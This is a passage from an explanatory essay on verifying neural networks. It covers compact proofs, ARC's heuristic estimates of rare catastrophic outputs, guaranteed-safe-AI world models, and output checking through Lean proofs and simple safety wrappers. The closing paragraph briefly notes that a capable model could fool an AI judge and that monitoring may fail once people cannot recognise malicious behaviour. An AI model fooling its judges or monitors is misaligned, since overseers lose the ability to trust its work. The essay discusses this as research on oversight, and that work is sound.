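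The models are equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they must allow for weights that the explanation doesn't cover, and those allowances can grow very quickly. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign must allow for 100. In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights, and one pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only that pattern causes a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each grid separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

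They suspect that larger networks will often contain noise that does little harm, but with no short explanation of why it does so little. This would be a problem even if people understood the model's main method perfectly.

### What incompressible knowledge would mean for proofs

The incompressibility claim implies, in part, a minimum amount of reading for proofs of this kind. Suppose we check a model against an official list of a billion unrelated facts of 40 bits each, or five gigabytes in total. A checker that skipped an entry would miss an error in that fact, so it has to read the whole list. No explanation can shorten the list, but a computer can read five gigabytes in seconds.

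The claim also rules out verifying a model by proving that it always gives the same outputs as a much shorter program that runs just as fast, because under the claim no such program exists. A much shorter program with the same outputs would have to be slower, just as working out the best chess move from the rules is slower than looking it up in a tablebase. A proof can still use a slow program, but it may then take a long time to check. A proof that works from the weights would have to keep nearly all of them or, like the shorter proofs above, accept a weaker guarantee.

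None of this makes proofs astronomically long. A vocabulary of 65,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token questions, too many to test. A proof that used each of 1.6 trillion weights a few hundred times would be tiny by comparison. The shortest useful proofs for Gross and colleagues' models take about 250 operations per weight. Whether a large model has such a proof depends on how its weights interact, so we can't tell from its description length.

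Later work has extended compact proofs only slightly towards such models. One team produced a more detailed explanation of a network that had learned group operations, which include modular addition. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), by a different team, reports that this explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. The paper also proposes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe several layers of a model with one shared list of features.

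The proposed proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, the proof would have to allow for an initial error growing 59,000-fold, even if it actually shrank. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful guarantees for single blocks of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the model.

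### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *AlgZoo* networks appeared in the last section, no longer requires proof. Its researchers look for heuristic arguments, in which they estimate a network's behaviour from its structure and assume that errors are unrelated unless they know of a reason for a connection. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 each could add up to 100 in the worst case, but if they are unrelated, the total is typically about 1. The estimate can be wrong if the researchers have missed a connection.

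ARC's main aim is to estimate the probability of rare disasters. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three one-in-a-million conditions all hold. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million test runs, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

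Under ARC's plan, an explanation may be about as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided an algorithm can use it to make estimates. Incompressible weights would therefore not rule out the plan. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

The latest results concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. The method calculates the averages, spreads and correlations of the values in each layer from those in the layer before. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random testing for networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With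 eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than random testing.

The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. Random testing with the same amount of computation would nearly always find no such events.

Random networks have learned nothing, so these results do not show that the method works for a network with a large store of knowledge. Wu and colleagues expect that analyzing trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. ARC still can't explain its trained network of 432 weights well enough to beat random testing.

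In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network.

### Guarantees about the outside world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof or a quantified guarantee that the AI system's effects will be acceptable if the world model is right. A proof can cover situations that nobody thought to test. The guarantee also need not depend on understanding the system's weights. For example, a large,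 opaque model could design a controller for a power station, and the verifier could check only the controller.

The main criticism is that few dangers can be described precisely enough for a proof. Even for ACAS Xu, proving rules about the advice doesn't prove that aircraft following it won't collide. Proving that also requires a model of how aircraft move and respond. Katz and colleagues mention another team that used such a model to look for situations in which the table's advice always prevents a collision. If the model is poor, even a valid proof may be little guide to what will happen. Aircraft obey well-known equations, but nobody has comparable equations for how a message will affect the person who reads it, or how a new molecule will affect every patient.

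This limits guaranteed safety mainly to areas where engineers already have reliable models, such as flight control, electronic circuits and some kinds of software. Storing less knowledge in the AI system would not remove the limit, because engineers would still lack reliable models of other parts of the world.

### Checking the output

For some tasks, people can check the output instead of verifying the model. A mathematical proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, and a simple program can check each step. The Lean proof assistant relies on a small trusted core, and other programs can check its proofs independently, according to its chief architect (*Lean*, de Moura, 2026). A mathematician therefore has to trust only the checker, even if a model with trillions of unreadable weights found the proof. This is the best reply to the idea that a system must be compact before people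 can rely on its work.

Mathematicians already depend on this arrangement. According to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026), about 45 per cent (about 325) of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check. Earlier, The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that OpenAI released a Lean proof with each of the ten solutions. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a similar system from the company Axiom, in which the model also translates the problem into Lean.

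A person still has to check that translation carefully. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If the translation leaves out a condition, a valid proof may answer an easier question. But reading one statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking a long proof, and that work doesn't increase with the number of weights in the model.

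Checking outputs can also help with verifiers, which are complicated programs and have bugs too. In the 2026 contest, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. People wrote the second-placed program mostly by instructing Anthropic's Claude. When a verifier reports that a network breaks a rule, the organisers can check by running the network on the supposed counterexample. They have no equally simple test when it reports that the rule always holds, so they hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

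A simple check can guarantee a property of a whole system. Suppose a few lines of code examine every piece of advice from an ACAS Xu network and replace "clear of conflict" with a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead. The combined system can then never advise "clear of conflict" in that situation, whatever the network has learned. Verifying this takes seconds, compared with hours for the network alone. The method works only if the rule is easy to state and the replacement is safe, and choosing a safe turn may be as hard as the original task.

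Many tasks have no such checker. To check a date of birth, for example, someone has to compare it with a record. A model that cites a document from an external library makes this easier, but the document may be wrong. It is harder still to check whether a summary is fair, a diagnosis is right or a company's plan is wise, because people can't state the requirement exactly. Tests can catch many faults in a computer program but may miss one that appears only in unusual conditions.

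Another AI model can judge work of this kind, but the judge may be as opaque as the model it judges. *Competing with sampling* warns that a more capable model could find ways to fool the judge. People can't always judge the work either. According to *Returning to ARC*, even researchers who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.
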